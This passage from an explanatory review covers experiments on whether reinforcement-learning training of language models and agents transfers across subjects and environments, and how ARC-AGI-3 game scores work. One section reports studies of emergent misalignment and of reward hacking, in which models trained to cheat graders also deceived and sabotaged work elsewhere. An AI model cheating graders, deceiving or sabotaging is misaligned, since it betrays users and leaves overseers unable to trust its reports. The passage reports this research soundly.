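A controlled experiment can isolate the effect of training, which comparing release dates can't do. Researchers take identical copies of one model, train each one on a different subject, and test them all on the same questions to see how far the training carries over. Many experiments use single-answer problems, such as mathematics questions or logic puzzles, because these are easy to run and mark.

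### Practising only mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. This 14-billion-parameter model is a *base* model, meaning it hasn't yet been trained to act as an assistant. They trained one copy using GRPO, with a reward for correct answers, and another to imitate a larger model's worked solutions to problems from the same set. The table gives average scores.

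| Tests | Before training | After imitation | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Science, coding, planning and health care | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Conversation, following instructions, common sense and false claims | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper gives 60.0% where the table has 51.0%, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0%.)

Both copies improved a lot at mathematics, but the one that imitated solutions lost more than half its score on the tests in the last row. GRPO trains a model on its own attempts, whereas imitation trains it to write like another model. Huan and colleagues found that GRPO changed the original model's word probabilities much less than imitation did.

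The gains outside mathematics were uneven. About two-thirds of the improvement in the middle row came from a single planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4% after GRPO and to 68.6% after imitation. Scores rose by 15 points on graduate-level science and 11 on coding, but by fewer than 3 on health-care questions.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion with a much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. After the model trained on 40,000 mathematics problems, its score rose by 3.1 points in mathematics and fell by 1.8 points on everything else combined. Coding improved, so the loss came from tests that depend on knowledge, which covered law, medicine, finance and fact-checking. The gap between mathematics and the rest widened during training and then levelled off. Llama-3.2-3B, a model from another family, gained 6.5 points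 in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere, so a loss outside the trained subject isn't inevitable.

Another copy of the 1.5B model was trained on 40,000 problems from many subjects, excluding mathematics and coding. It got better at mathematics but significantly worse on the knowledge tests, which were closest to its training. Training a model on problems from a neglected area therefore doesn't guarantee improvement there. One possible reason is that such a small model has too little knowledge of law or medicine for practice at reasoning to help, and a right-or-wrong score doesn't supply missing facts, such as what a statute requires.

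Hu and colleagues also compared 18 openly available models with the versions they were trained from. Reinforcement learning raised scores by an average of 2.9 points in the subjects each model was trained on and lowered them by 3.2 points elsewhere. A few extreme results affect both averages, but the medians (+1.7 and −2.5) show a similar gap. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the models' training differed in many ways and eight of the 18 got worse even in the subjects they were trained on.

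### Learning to use a tool

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, trained models to write and run Python programs while solving mathematics problems. They then tested the models with the same tool on three sets of questions, which covered graduate science, university theorems and general subjects such as business and biology.

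| Average on the three sets | Untrained, no tool | Untrained, with tool | Trained on mathematics, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.7% | 38.7% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.8% | 46.6% | 62.0% |

The untrained models did worse with Python than without it, so training partly taught them how to use it. That skill is useful in any subject that involves calculation. Compared with its untrained score without Python, the smaller model gained 13 points on the general questions but only 3 on graduate science. The main results don't include a model trained on the same problems without Python, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the tool and how much from practising mathematics.

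A chemistry example in the paper shows that practice at mathematics can leave out the conventions of another field. The model has to find the final pressure of nitric oxide gas from an equilibrium constant of 0.060 and starting pressures in torr (760 torr make one atmosphere). Its program puts the torr figures straight into the formula and calculates that the pressure falls from 43 to about 37 torr. But chemists normally state such constants for pressures in atmospheres or bars. Converting the units first reverses the direction of the reaction, so the pressure rises.

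### Which subjects need practice of their own

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, took 3,000 problems from each of six subjects. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Base and its 32-billion-parameter version on each subject. Performance in mathematics, coding and science improved even when a copy was trained on a different subject. Performance on logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting a program's output without running it improved mainly with direct training. Another copy, trained on all six subjects, did about as well in each as the copy trained on that subject alone, or better.

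Cheng and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from pretraining. Qwen's pretraining included a lot of mathematics, code and science, so training on almost any kind of reasoning brings out its abilities in those subjects. If they are right, two of the competing explanations for jaggedness combine, because a model needs purpose-built environments most in subjects where its pretraining included little material.

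The choice of problems within a subject also affects how well training transfers to other subjects. When the 7B model was trained only on hard mathematics problems instead of a mixture, it scored 5.9 points higher on AIME 2024 but 9.2 points lower on simple coding exercises.

### New skills and old ones brought out

When training on one subject raises a model's score on another, the model may have learned something new. Or it may have had the ability since pretraining but scored poorly, perhaps because it put its answers where the grader couldn't find them. In the second case, researchers say that training *elicited* the ability.

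Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the base model and the *instruct* model, which its developers had already taught to follow instructions. One of their tests used Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house and what each person owns.

| Practice | Base model's Zebra score | Instruct model's Zebra score |
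|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 31.5% |
| Mathematics | 21.5% | 29.7% |
| Coding | 31.2% | 32.1% |
| Working out who is lying | 30.7% | 17.9% |
| Logic grids | 34.6% | 36.2% |

The base model improved at Zebra puzzles after almost any kind of practice, but most of this gain probably came from eliciting an ability it already had. The instruct model scored about as well without this practice as the base model did after it, and practising coding raised the instruct model's score by less than a point. The base model's score also depended on the prompt format, which supports this explanation. After practising puzzles about liars, it scored 30.7% on Zebra puzzles with the prompt format used in training and 0.6% with another format.

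Answer format can also cause apparent losses. The base model's average coding score fell from 67.5% to 29.6% after training on an arithmetic game, while the instruct model's fell only from 72.9% to 70.5%. Li and colleagues noticed that training with rigidly structured answers could make the base model's later answers hard for a grader to read.

Some transfer remains in the instruct model. Training on puzzles about who is lying raised its score on MATH-500, a standard set of contest problems, from 69.0% to 73.2%. The same training raised its score on new puzzles about liars from 10% to 99% but nearly halved its score on Zebra puzzles. Both are logic puzzles, so "logic" may be too broad to count as one domain.

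Cheng and colleagues review further evidence of elicitation from experiments in which models became better at mathematics after training with random or deliberately wrong rewards, or on a single example. Random or wrong rewards can't teach a model which solutions are correct, so they must change how it uses what it already knows. These effects were strong in Qwen models and much weaker in other families. Many of the transfer experiments also use Qwen models, so elicitation may account for more of their gains than it would with other models.

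Another way to look for new abilities is to give both the original and the trained model many tries. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability *p*,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

In an invented case, the original model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set, while the trained model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, training raises the score from 5% to 60%. With 64 attempts, the original model solves 1 − 0.95^64 ≈ 96% of the problems and the trained model still solves 60%. Training made the model more reliable on some problems but did not enable it to solve any that the original model could not.

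Cheng and colleagues found a similar crossover on AIME 2024. Their 7B model, trained on all six subjects, beat its base model when each had only a few attempts, but the base model caught up at 64 attempts. The 32B model kept its lead at every number of attempts tested. Both sizes also solved Zebra puzzles that their base models did not solve even with many attempts, which suggests that reinforcement learning can teach new skills. The test isn't conclusive, because making a trained model's answers more random raised its pass@k. A base model could also appear unable to solve a puzzle because it rarely gives a readable answer.

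### Simple games and mathematics

A model can improve at mathematics without seeing any mathematics during reinforcement learning. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a model play both sides of three games: tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker called Kuhn poker, and a negotiation over resources. A win scores 1 and a loss −1. The training program compares each result with the average for that game and side, because moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe. The opponent gets stronger as the model does, so nobody has to write harder tasks.

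After this training, Qwen3-4B-Base's average on eight reasoning tests, six of them in mathematics, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, and Qwen3-8B-Base's rose from 39.5% to 49.6%. For comparison, the researchers trained the 4B model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model, which raised its average to 39.7%. Training against a fixed opponent didn't work, because the model learned to exploit that opponent's habits. In another project, ViGaL, researchers found that practice at visual games also improved performance in mathematics.

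Training probably produced part of these gains by eliciting abilities the models already had. Poker alone took the 4B model to 43.4%, so adding the other two games made little difference. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions, gained only 2 points from the three games, but it belongs to a different model family, which could also explain the smaller gain. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already been trained to reason, still improved.

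### Four hundred generated environments

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) tested whether variety in the training environments itself helps. They wrote 400 small environments, each with a question template, a program that generates problems and a program that marks the answers. The tasks include sorting lists, solving Sudoku puzzles and finding a route that visits every point in a network once. The model has to work out each answer by reasoning, without running code.

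Many of the environments use problems that are easier to check than to solve, an asymmetry Wei described. To create an integration problem, for example, the generator picks a function, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative to integrate. The grader differentiates the model's answer and compares the result with that derivative, so it never has to integrate.

Each environment adjusts its difficulty to the model. In sorting, a level-*d* list contains roughly 3 × 1.1^*d* numbers, which is 3 at level 0 and about 20 at level 20. Training begins at level 0. The program adds the next level once the model gets at least 90% of its hardest problems right over a minimum number of attempts, and it keeps only the top four levels in use. This produces more groups of attempts with the mixed results that GRPO needs. The share of such groups fell to zero with a fixed range of easy problems, as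 the model mastered them, and stayed low with a very wide fixed range.

The main experiment began with ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its developers had already trained it for over 20,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic and following instructions, until it stopped improving.

| Further training | GPU-hours | Average gain on six benchmarks |
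|---|---|---|
| 400 new environments | About 1,100 | 3.37 points |
| More of the original problems | 3,600 | 0.49 points |

Four of the benchmarks test mathematics, one tests coding and one tests logic. Training on new environments clearly improved this model more than repeating old problems, but the new environments also adjusted their difficulty, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. It also doesn't compare new environments with a better learning method.

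In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues varied only the number of training environments. They trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, then tested them on 50 held-out environments. All four models did better when trained on more environments. Since a single environment can generate unlimited problems, the improvement came from the variety of problems rather than their number. This is direct evidence that adding environments can raise ability beyond the trained tasks, although the same team wrote the training and test environments in a similar style.

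The training method also mattered, since adjusting the difficulty of the same 256 environments gave better results than a fixed range covering every level the models had reached. The paper doesn't compare the resources the two improvements required, so it can't show whether environments are what limits performance.

Zeng and colleagues also trained another 1.5B model, OpenThinker3, on either the 400 environments or DeepMath-103K, a collection of 103,000 mathematics problems. With equal training, the environments raised the model's average score on the six benchmarks by about 2 points more than DeepMath-103K did. DeepMath-103K had taken about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours to build. Zeng and colleagues call their approach far cheaper but don't say what their own work cost. When they had leading models write the environments, they found it hard to get clear questions and reliable graders without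 human help. Reflection's later use of agents for this work suggests that it may be getting easier.

### What seems to carry over

Researchers have looked for transferable habits in the models' written reasoning. After GRPO on mathematics, Huan and colleagues found that the words whose probability changed most included "But" and "So", which often introduce a correction or a next step. Liu and colleagues found that three patterns from the games reappeared in later mathematics solutions: working through cases one by one, weighing outcomes by their probability, and spotting regularities. Zeng and colleagues think that tracing a program by hand teaches a model to split up a problem, check its work and backtrack when an approach fails.

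These habits could plausibly explain transfer, but finding them in a model's reasoning doesn't prove that they caused the higher scores. The evidence for persistence is mixed. When Cheng and colleagues trained models on a single subject, answers grew longer in mathematics and science but shorter in coding, logic and questions about tables. A model may therefore learn to persist on some kinds of problems and to be brief on others.

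Knowledge of a subject carries over much less. A model can check its arithmetic in any subject, but doing so doesn't supply facts it never learned. In Huan and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics barely improved health-care scores, and in Hu and colleagues' experiments it lowered scores on the knowledge tests. o1 showed a similar pattern on a far larger scale, with much bigger gains in physics than in biology.

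### From small models to frontier ones

The models in these experiments have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and the results conflict on the effect of model size. In Cheng and colleagues' work, the larger model went further beyond its base model's abilities. When Hu and colleagues compared different sizes of the same models, gains in the trained subject grew faster with size than gains in other subjects. Neither trend is a safe guide to models far outside this range.

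The models also differ in their starting points. A base model that hardly knows how to present an answer can gain 30 points from elicitation, but a frontier model has already had that training. Frontier developers also train on many subjects together, so what one extra subject adds to a broad mixture matters more to them. The ProRL-1.5B-v2 experiment comes closest to that situation, and its gain was only 3.37 points. The order of training may matter too, since *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that the effects of mathematics, science, logic and puzzles on one another are asymmetric and depend on the order in which a model practises them.

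Experiments on small models show that training on one subject can improve performance on others, and that training on a subject doesn't always improve performance on it. They can't show how large either effect is in a frontier model, or whether it holds for agents that act over many steps. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees judged that mathematics tasks transfer poorly, but gave no measurement. To measure the effect, a developer would have to publish results from two full-scale training runs, one that included a subject and one that left it out.

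## Experiments that train agents in one multi-step environment and test them in others

In a multi-step task, an agent must reason, notice what each action has changed, recover from mistakes and use only the commands that the environment accepts. Habits learned in one environment may therefore be useless or even harmful in another. Liu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, measured this by training a small agent in one environment at a time and testing it in the others.

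### Four text environments

The agent was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and it read text and typed commands in all four environments. In WebShop, it had to search a simulated online shop for a product that fit a description. In Sokoban, it had to push a box across a small grid to a target, and a box pushed into a corner could not be moved out. ALFWorld is the simulated household, and SciWorld is the simulated laboratory, where one task is to find out whether an unknown substance conducts electricity.

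The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, and a score near zero can't fall much further. Liu and colleagues therefore prepared two starting versions. One had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop. The other imitated expert demonstrations from SciWorld, mixed with ordinary attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained copies of each with GRPO for 150 steps in a single environment, repeated every run three times, and averaged the success rates of the last four saved copies. These are the results for the version that had imitated demonstrations:

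| Trained in | ALFWorld score | WebShop score | Sokoban score | SciWorld score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting version) | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

Scores in the trained environment rose by between 20 and 61 points. All twelve scores in the other environments fell, by about 4 points on average. With the other starting version, four of the six scores in other environments fell, some by much more. That version's WebShop score dropped from 34.4% to about 15% after training in either ALFWorld or Sokoban.

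If large agents behaved like this, developers' choices would matter more, because agents would get worse at a neglected domain each time developers trained them for something else. But the losses here are small compared with the gains, and they come from training in only one environment, which no commercial developer does.

### Which environments do the least harm

Training in some environments did less damage than training in others. Liu and colleagues identified two properties that might explain the difference. *State information richness* is how much the agent has to read before each action, which they measured in characters. *Planning complexity* is the length of the chain of actions a task needs, which they measured as the average number of steps per attempt, counting every failure as the maximum of 50.

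| Trained in | Average loss in the other three | Characters per state | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2.2 points | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | 3.7 points | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | 4.7 points | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | 6.7 points | 1,572 | 42.0 |

The two least harmful environments score fairly high on both measures, while WebShop needs less planning and ALFWorld gives the agent less to read. But four environments are very few for separating two causes, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive. The planning measure also largely reflects how often the agent fails. If the agent failed 86% of its Sokoban attempts, as it did in the main test, failures alone would account for 43 of the 44 steps. *WebGym* (2026) also gives a reason not to favour hard tasks too heavily. When its developers gave medium and hard web-browsing tasks extra weight,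 the agent kept repeating a smaller set of tasks and its test score eventually began to fall. Training only on easy tasks was more stable and worked surprisingly well.

Liu and colleagues stress that an abstract puzzle can be better training than a realistic simulation. Training on Sokoban led to better results in SciWorld than training on ALFWorld did, although ALFWorld resembles SciWorld much more closely. But both lowered the SciWorld score, from 18.0% to 13.0% after Sokoban and to 10.0% after ALFWorld. Training on WebShop lowered it least, to 13.8%. Sokoban's advantage over ALFWorld also disappeared with longer training, as the SciWorld score was 9.7% after 300 steps of Sokoban instead of 150. The longer training did leave the agent better at WebShop than ALFWorld training had (36.9% against 30.5%), so realism still looks like a poor guide to what transfers.

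To test the first property directly, they added irrelevant detail to what the agent read during training. In ALFWorld, they added sentences about objects the task didn't need, such as a cracked bowl or a greasy pan. In WebShop, they added advertisements and extra product features. The goals, commands and graders stayed the same, and about half of the attempts included the extra text.

| Trained in | Change in combined score elsewhere, after brief WebShop practice | Change in combined score elsewhere, after demonstrations |
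|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | +20% | +7% |
| WebShop | +22% | +33% |
| Sokoban | +30% | +6% |

(The changes in the middle column follow from the paper's individual scores. The percentages it prints for that version are higher.)

The extra detail probably taught the agent to pick out what mattered instead of relying on the fixed layout of one environment. It reduced the harm but produced little positive transfer, since 14 of the 15 scores in untrained environments remained below their starting values. Still, adding a few templates of filler text takes very little work compared with building a new environment.

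In some cases, removing the agent's written reasoning made a bigger difference. Liu and colleagues normally had the agent write out its reasoning before each action. When they turned this off during both training and testing, the score in WebShop of the agent trained in ALFWorld fell from 30.5% to 1.0%. With the other starting version, its score in ALFWorld itself rose slightly, from 73% to 77%. Evidently, an agent can learn to do well in one environment through shortcuts that don't work elsewhere. Not every score fell without reasoning, but the result shows that transfer depends on how the agent works as well as on the choice of environments.

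### What mid-training protects

Training a model to imitate demonstrations before reinforcement learning resembles the mid-training that commercial developers do, so comparing models that started reinforcement learning with and without it shows which abilities this stage protects. The demonstrations covered ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld, but not Sokoban.

| Trained in, then tested in | Did the demonstrations cover the test? | Without demonstrations | With demonstrations |
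|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, then WebShop | Yes | 34.4% → 15.0% | 38.3% → 34.0% |
| ALFWorld, then WebShop | Yes | 34.4% → 15.2% | 38.3% → 30.5% |
| WebShop, then ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8% → 10.8% | 21.9% → 17.0% |
| Sokoban, then ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8% → 20.5% | 21.9% → 20.0% |
| ALFWorld, then Sokoban | No | 12.5% → 14.0% | 14.1% → 9.8% |
| WebShop, then Sokoban | No | 12.5% → 12.8% | 14.1% → 9.0% |

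Later training in other environments did much less damage to performance in environments that the demonstrations covered. In Sokoban, which the demonstrations left out, the effect of later training changed from a slight gain to a loss of about a third. Mid-training seems to make some abilities harder to overwrite and the rest easier.

The protection also took little effort, because the ALFWorld and WebShop examples were the model's own attempts, with the failures left in. Training on examples of how an environment responds may be enough to preserve an ability, even when the examples don't show how to succeed.

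The evidence for the harmful side of the trade-off comes from one uncovered environment, where scores were already low. If the harm occurs more widely, mid-training data also affects which tasks an agent does well. If developers left a domain out of both stages, the agent would get no practice in it and its abilities there would be less protected. Frontier developers can reduce this risk by using a broad mid-training mixture, as Liu and colleagues advise.

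### Small gains instead of losses

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* and found that models usually improved in environments they hadn't been trained in. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, a question-answering task with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game based on Minecraft (TextCraft) and a grid world (BabyAI).

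| Model | Average gain in the trained environment | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.7 points | 3.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5 points | 3.4 points |

The agents gained about one point in other environments for every 12 to 15 points they gained in the one they were trained in. At that rate, a developer would have to train an agent in a great many environments before it became good at one it had never seen.

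The two experiments got opposite results even for the same pair of environments. Training in ALFWorld raised the 7B Qwen model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 34.3%, but lowered Llama's from 34.4% to 15.2%. The difference may come from the model family, since Qwen models often improve after almost any training. Llama had also already practised WebShop, so it may have had less to gain from general practice at giving valid commands, and more to forget. Neither team tested these explanations against each other. *GlyphBench* (2026) cites a result from lmgame-Bench in which training on Sokoban or Tetris improved performance in other games, planning problems and WebShop.

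The results behind these averages also varied widely. SearchQA training raised the 7B model's WebShop score by 18 points. After training, the agent searched for the key details instead of pasting the whole shopping request into the search bar. BabyAI training cut the same model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the allowed actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues concluded that the agent had come to depend on the list. In both cases the agent carried over a habit from training, and whether the habit helped depended on the new environment.

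Transfer was much stronger within one environment. A 7B agent trained only on easy WebShop tasks improved from 17% to 78% on hard ones. Agents could also learn several environments in turn without losing much of what they had learned earlier. One trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft reached 82.5% in TextCraft, slightly better than an agent trained there alone, while its WebShop score fell only from 86.5% to 86.3%. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as mixing them. This supports the idea that uneven abilities reflect developers' choice of environments, because a developer who finds a weakness can add an environment for it without much loss of ability elsewhere.

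Gains also seem to be smaller on tasks that are less like the training tasks. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), which used a program to create its training environments, reports average gains of about 0.6 on the paper's scale for tasks close to those in training, but only 0.24 and 0.16 for two groups of tasks that required a different kind of decision. The trained model also gained 2.84 points on an outside test of tool use.

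### A much larger coding agent

All these agents are tiny compared with commercial ones. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained a much larger model, Kimi K2.7 Code, which is openly available and has a trillion parameters. The training was one pass through 1,700 expert-written programming tasks. A grader gave the agent credit for each requirement it met, but zero if it broke anything that had worked before.

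The model improved on all six coding benchmarks tested. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult repairs to real software, and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. On SWE-Marathon, where building a complete system can take hours, it solved five of 20 tasks, up from one. The gains also held on the two tests that used a different *harness* (the software around a model that manages its tools, memory and context) from the one in training.

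Mehta and colleagues think the model learned to finish its work rather than learning new facts about programming. Before training, its typical failed attempt on one benchmark already passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. It tended to drop a requirement, or to test only the cases its code already handled. After training, it checked its work more independently. When asked to write a file decompressor with no working example to compare against, it first wrote a compressor to make its own test files.

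These examples come mainly from tasks that only the trained model solved, so they were bound to make it look more careful. All three researchers work at Surge AI, which also built the training tasks, and the scores come from single runs. By Liu and colleagues' definition, most of this is close to in-domain generalisation, since the training and tests all involve code. The Surge AI researchers also cite their own earlier experiment, in which the training and test domains were less alike. Training a model on long office tasks, with no software engineering, raised its score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. If careful working habits explain this gain, training in an environment for one profession can improve a model's work in another, provided it already has the knowledge it needs there.

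### Building environments for missing abilities

If environments are the binding constraint, finding out what an agent lacks and building practice for it should work better than further training of the usual kind. Kang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, automated this procedure. One AI model reads an agent's successful and failed attempts and draws up a list of abilities, such as finding the right customer record. It then marks each ability in each attempt as present, lacking or not needed. For each ability,

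gap = share of failures that lack it − share of successes that lack it

where both shares include only attempts that needed the ability. Suppose 80 failed attempts needed the agent to check a refund rule, and it didn't do so in 40 of them. If 50 successful attempts needed the same check and 5 lacked it, the gap is 50% − 10% = 40 points. TRACE keeps an ability if the gap is at least 20 points and its absence appears in at least 10% of all failures. Comparing failures with successes filters out steps that agents often skip without consequence.

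Another model then writes an environment for each missing ability. Each environment keeps the original tools and rules but makes success depend mainly on that ability. The agent trains in these environments with GRPO, using a separate small set of extra weights for each ability. The system then learns which set to use as the agent works.

Kang and colleagues tested this on τ²-Bench, a collection of airline and retail customer-service tasks, and on SWE-bench Verified.

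| Training | τ²-Bench, Qwen3-30B | τ²-Bench, Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 50.0% |
| GRPO in the original environment | 37.8% | 53.7% |
| Descriptions of the missing abilities added to the prompt | 39.6% | 53.0% |
| GRPO in one purpose-built environment | 40.3% | 55.4% |
| TRACE with all its environments | 48.2% | 59.1% |

On SWE-bench Verified, TRACE raised the older model from 26.0% to 41.0% and the newer one from 68.0% to 73.2%. The newer model gained fewer points, but it started with fewer failures. Across the two benchmarks, TRACE removed 16 to 18% of the newer model's failures and 20 to 23% of the older model's.

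The cleanest comparison is between GRPO in the original environment and GRPO in one purpose-built environment, because the learning method is the same. Training in the purpose-built environment raised the score by 2.5 points more for the older model and 1.7 more for the newer. The rest of TRACE's advantage can't be attributed to environments alone, because TRACE both added more environments and used a new way to combine what the agent had learned in them. TRACE was also meant to improve the agent on the same benchmark whose failures it targeted, and the paper's main text describes a separate set of training tasks only for SWE-bench Verified. TRACE therefore shows that a developer can repair a known weakness by building an environment to practice it, but it doesn't show that the repair helps with unfamiliar work.

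The procedure could also make choosing environments much faster. One pass of the analysis took about five minutes, and ten repeated runs found largely the same weaknesses. *Agent-World* (2026) describes a related step, in which a model ranks the environments where an agent does worst and writes guidelines for new tasks there. People still had to choose the benchmark and supply a way to tell success from failure, which many neglected domains lack.

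*ARISE* (Feng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also tracked an agent's weaknesses, but it kept the same 1,728 tasks throughout and changed how the agent used them. A model reads recent attempts and writes criteria for judging the agent's conduct, each paired with a hint on how to meet it. If the agent often fails a criterion, the system adds the hint to its instructions. Once the agent nearly always meets the criterion, the system retires the pair. Over the run, the system wrote 36 criteria and retired 21.

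The system also picks tasks that exercise weak abilities. It estimates the probability *p* that the agent will show a given ability on a given type of task and weights that combination by

weight = *p* × (1 − *p*)²

The weight is highest when *p* is one-third. It is low for abilities the agent has mastered and for those it hardly ever shows.

This training raised Qwen3.5-27B from 23.4% to 45.6% on SkillsBench, a set of long professional tasks, and from 41.6% to 50.6% on Terminal-Bench. The agent got no hints during the tests. Three other training methods raised the same model to 38.7–40.2% on SkillsBench, so at least two-thirds of ARISE's gain there didn't depend on its own additions. Feng and colleagues also trained a version on the same tasks that was scored only on the final result. ARISE needed 50 steps to reach the level this version reached after 150.

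That threefold saving is the kind of result the weak-learner explanation predicts, because the tasks stayed the same while the agent learned more from them. But the new criteria are also graders, and graders are part of the environment, so it is hard to separate a better environment from a better method here. Neither experiment compares the resources needed for the two kinds of improvement, so they don't show which one is limiting agents' abilities.

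### Conduct can spread further than skill

Narrow training can also change how a model behaves in unrelated settings. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate answers that contained insecure code and didn't warn the user about it. In some conversations on other subjects, the model then gave malicious advice or expressed hostility to people. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. It largely disappeared when users in the training data said they needed the code for a computer security class, so the code alone didn't cause it.

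Anthropic's researchers described a similar effect of reward hacking the same year. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat a grader, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to deceive and to sabotage work in other settings. When the researchers told it in the training instructions that exploiting the grader was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour mostly did not appear.

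This doesn't show that skills spread as widely as dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to choose one kind of behaviour over another, and a pretrained model can already produce many kinds. Its training text describes honest and dishonest people in all sorts of settings, so a single change in which of them it imitates can affect its behaviour in all of those settings. Competence also requires knowledge of each subject, which narrow training doesn't supply.

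Hostile behavior also doesn't have to spread as far as skill does to matter. Hostile answers to 5% of ordinary questions are a serious problem, but a model that completes only 5% of ordinary office tasks is of little use.

Working habits lie somewhere between the two. Checking one's work is a disposition, but it raises scores wherever the model knows enough to recognise a mistake. This could explain why training on office tasks helped with software, while training on mathematics did little for questions about health care. Because habits can carry over, a bad grader can also do harm outside its own domain. An agent that learns to cheat on programming tasks may also cheat on tasks for which nobody has built an environment.

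## How frontier models do in video games they have not seen

Outsiders can't control how a developer trains a frontier model, but they can test it on something it has probably never practised, such as an unfamiliar video game. When a game comes without instructions, the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal, so a memorised strategy is of little use. People can do this, so researchers can compare models with them. If models are good mainly at what they practised, they should play such games badly at first and improve quickly once developers train them on similar ones.

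### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which also runs the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or selects a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so fast reflexes don't help.

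One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but new players aren't told this. They see coloured shapes and have to find out by experiment which of them moves, what the others do and where to go. Random play sometimes solves the first level, and later levels combine the rules the player has discovered. A model receives the grid as text and is told only, in a short prompt, that it is playing a game and should try to win.

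The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions together. They also required that random play solve any level after the introductory ones no more than once in 10,000 tries.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them completed. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

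The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level,

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

where the human figure is roughly the median among people who completed the level. An agent that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores 1%. Levels the agent doesn't complete score 0. Later levels count for more, with level 2 weighing twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Here is an invented game with five levels:

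| Level | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 9% | 3 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 40 | Not completed | 0% | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | Not reached | 0% | 5 | 0 |

The game score is 1.77/15, or about 12%, although the agent completed three of the five levels. An agent that beats the human figure on a level earns a small bonus there, but its game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed.

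ARC Prize stops an agent once it has taken five times as many actions as a human on a level. An agent that finished every level just within that limit would score only 4%. Its score would rise to 25% if it improved to twice as many actions as a human, and to 100% if it matched the human number. A steady improvement in efficiency can therefore appear as a sudden jump in score.

ARC Prize published 25 of the games. It tests commercial models on another 55 *semi-private* games and takes official scores from this set. The developers of those models could in principle record these games. ARC Prize keeps a further 55 games fully private for its prize competition. The private games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones. Most outside researchers can use only the public games, which have 183 levels according to *Schema* (2026).

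### From under 1% to nearly 100%

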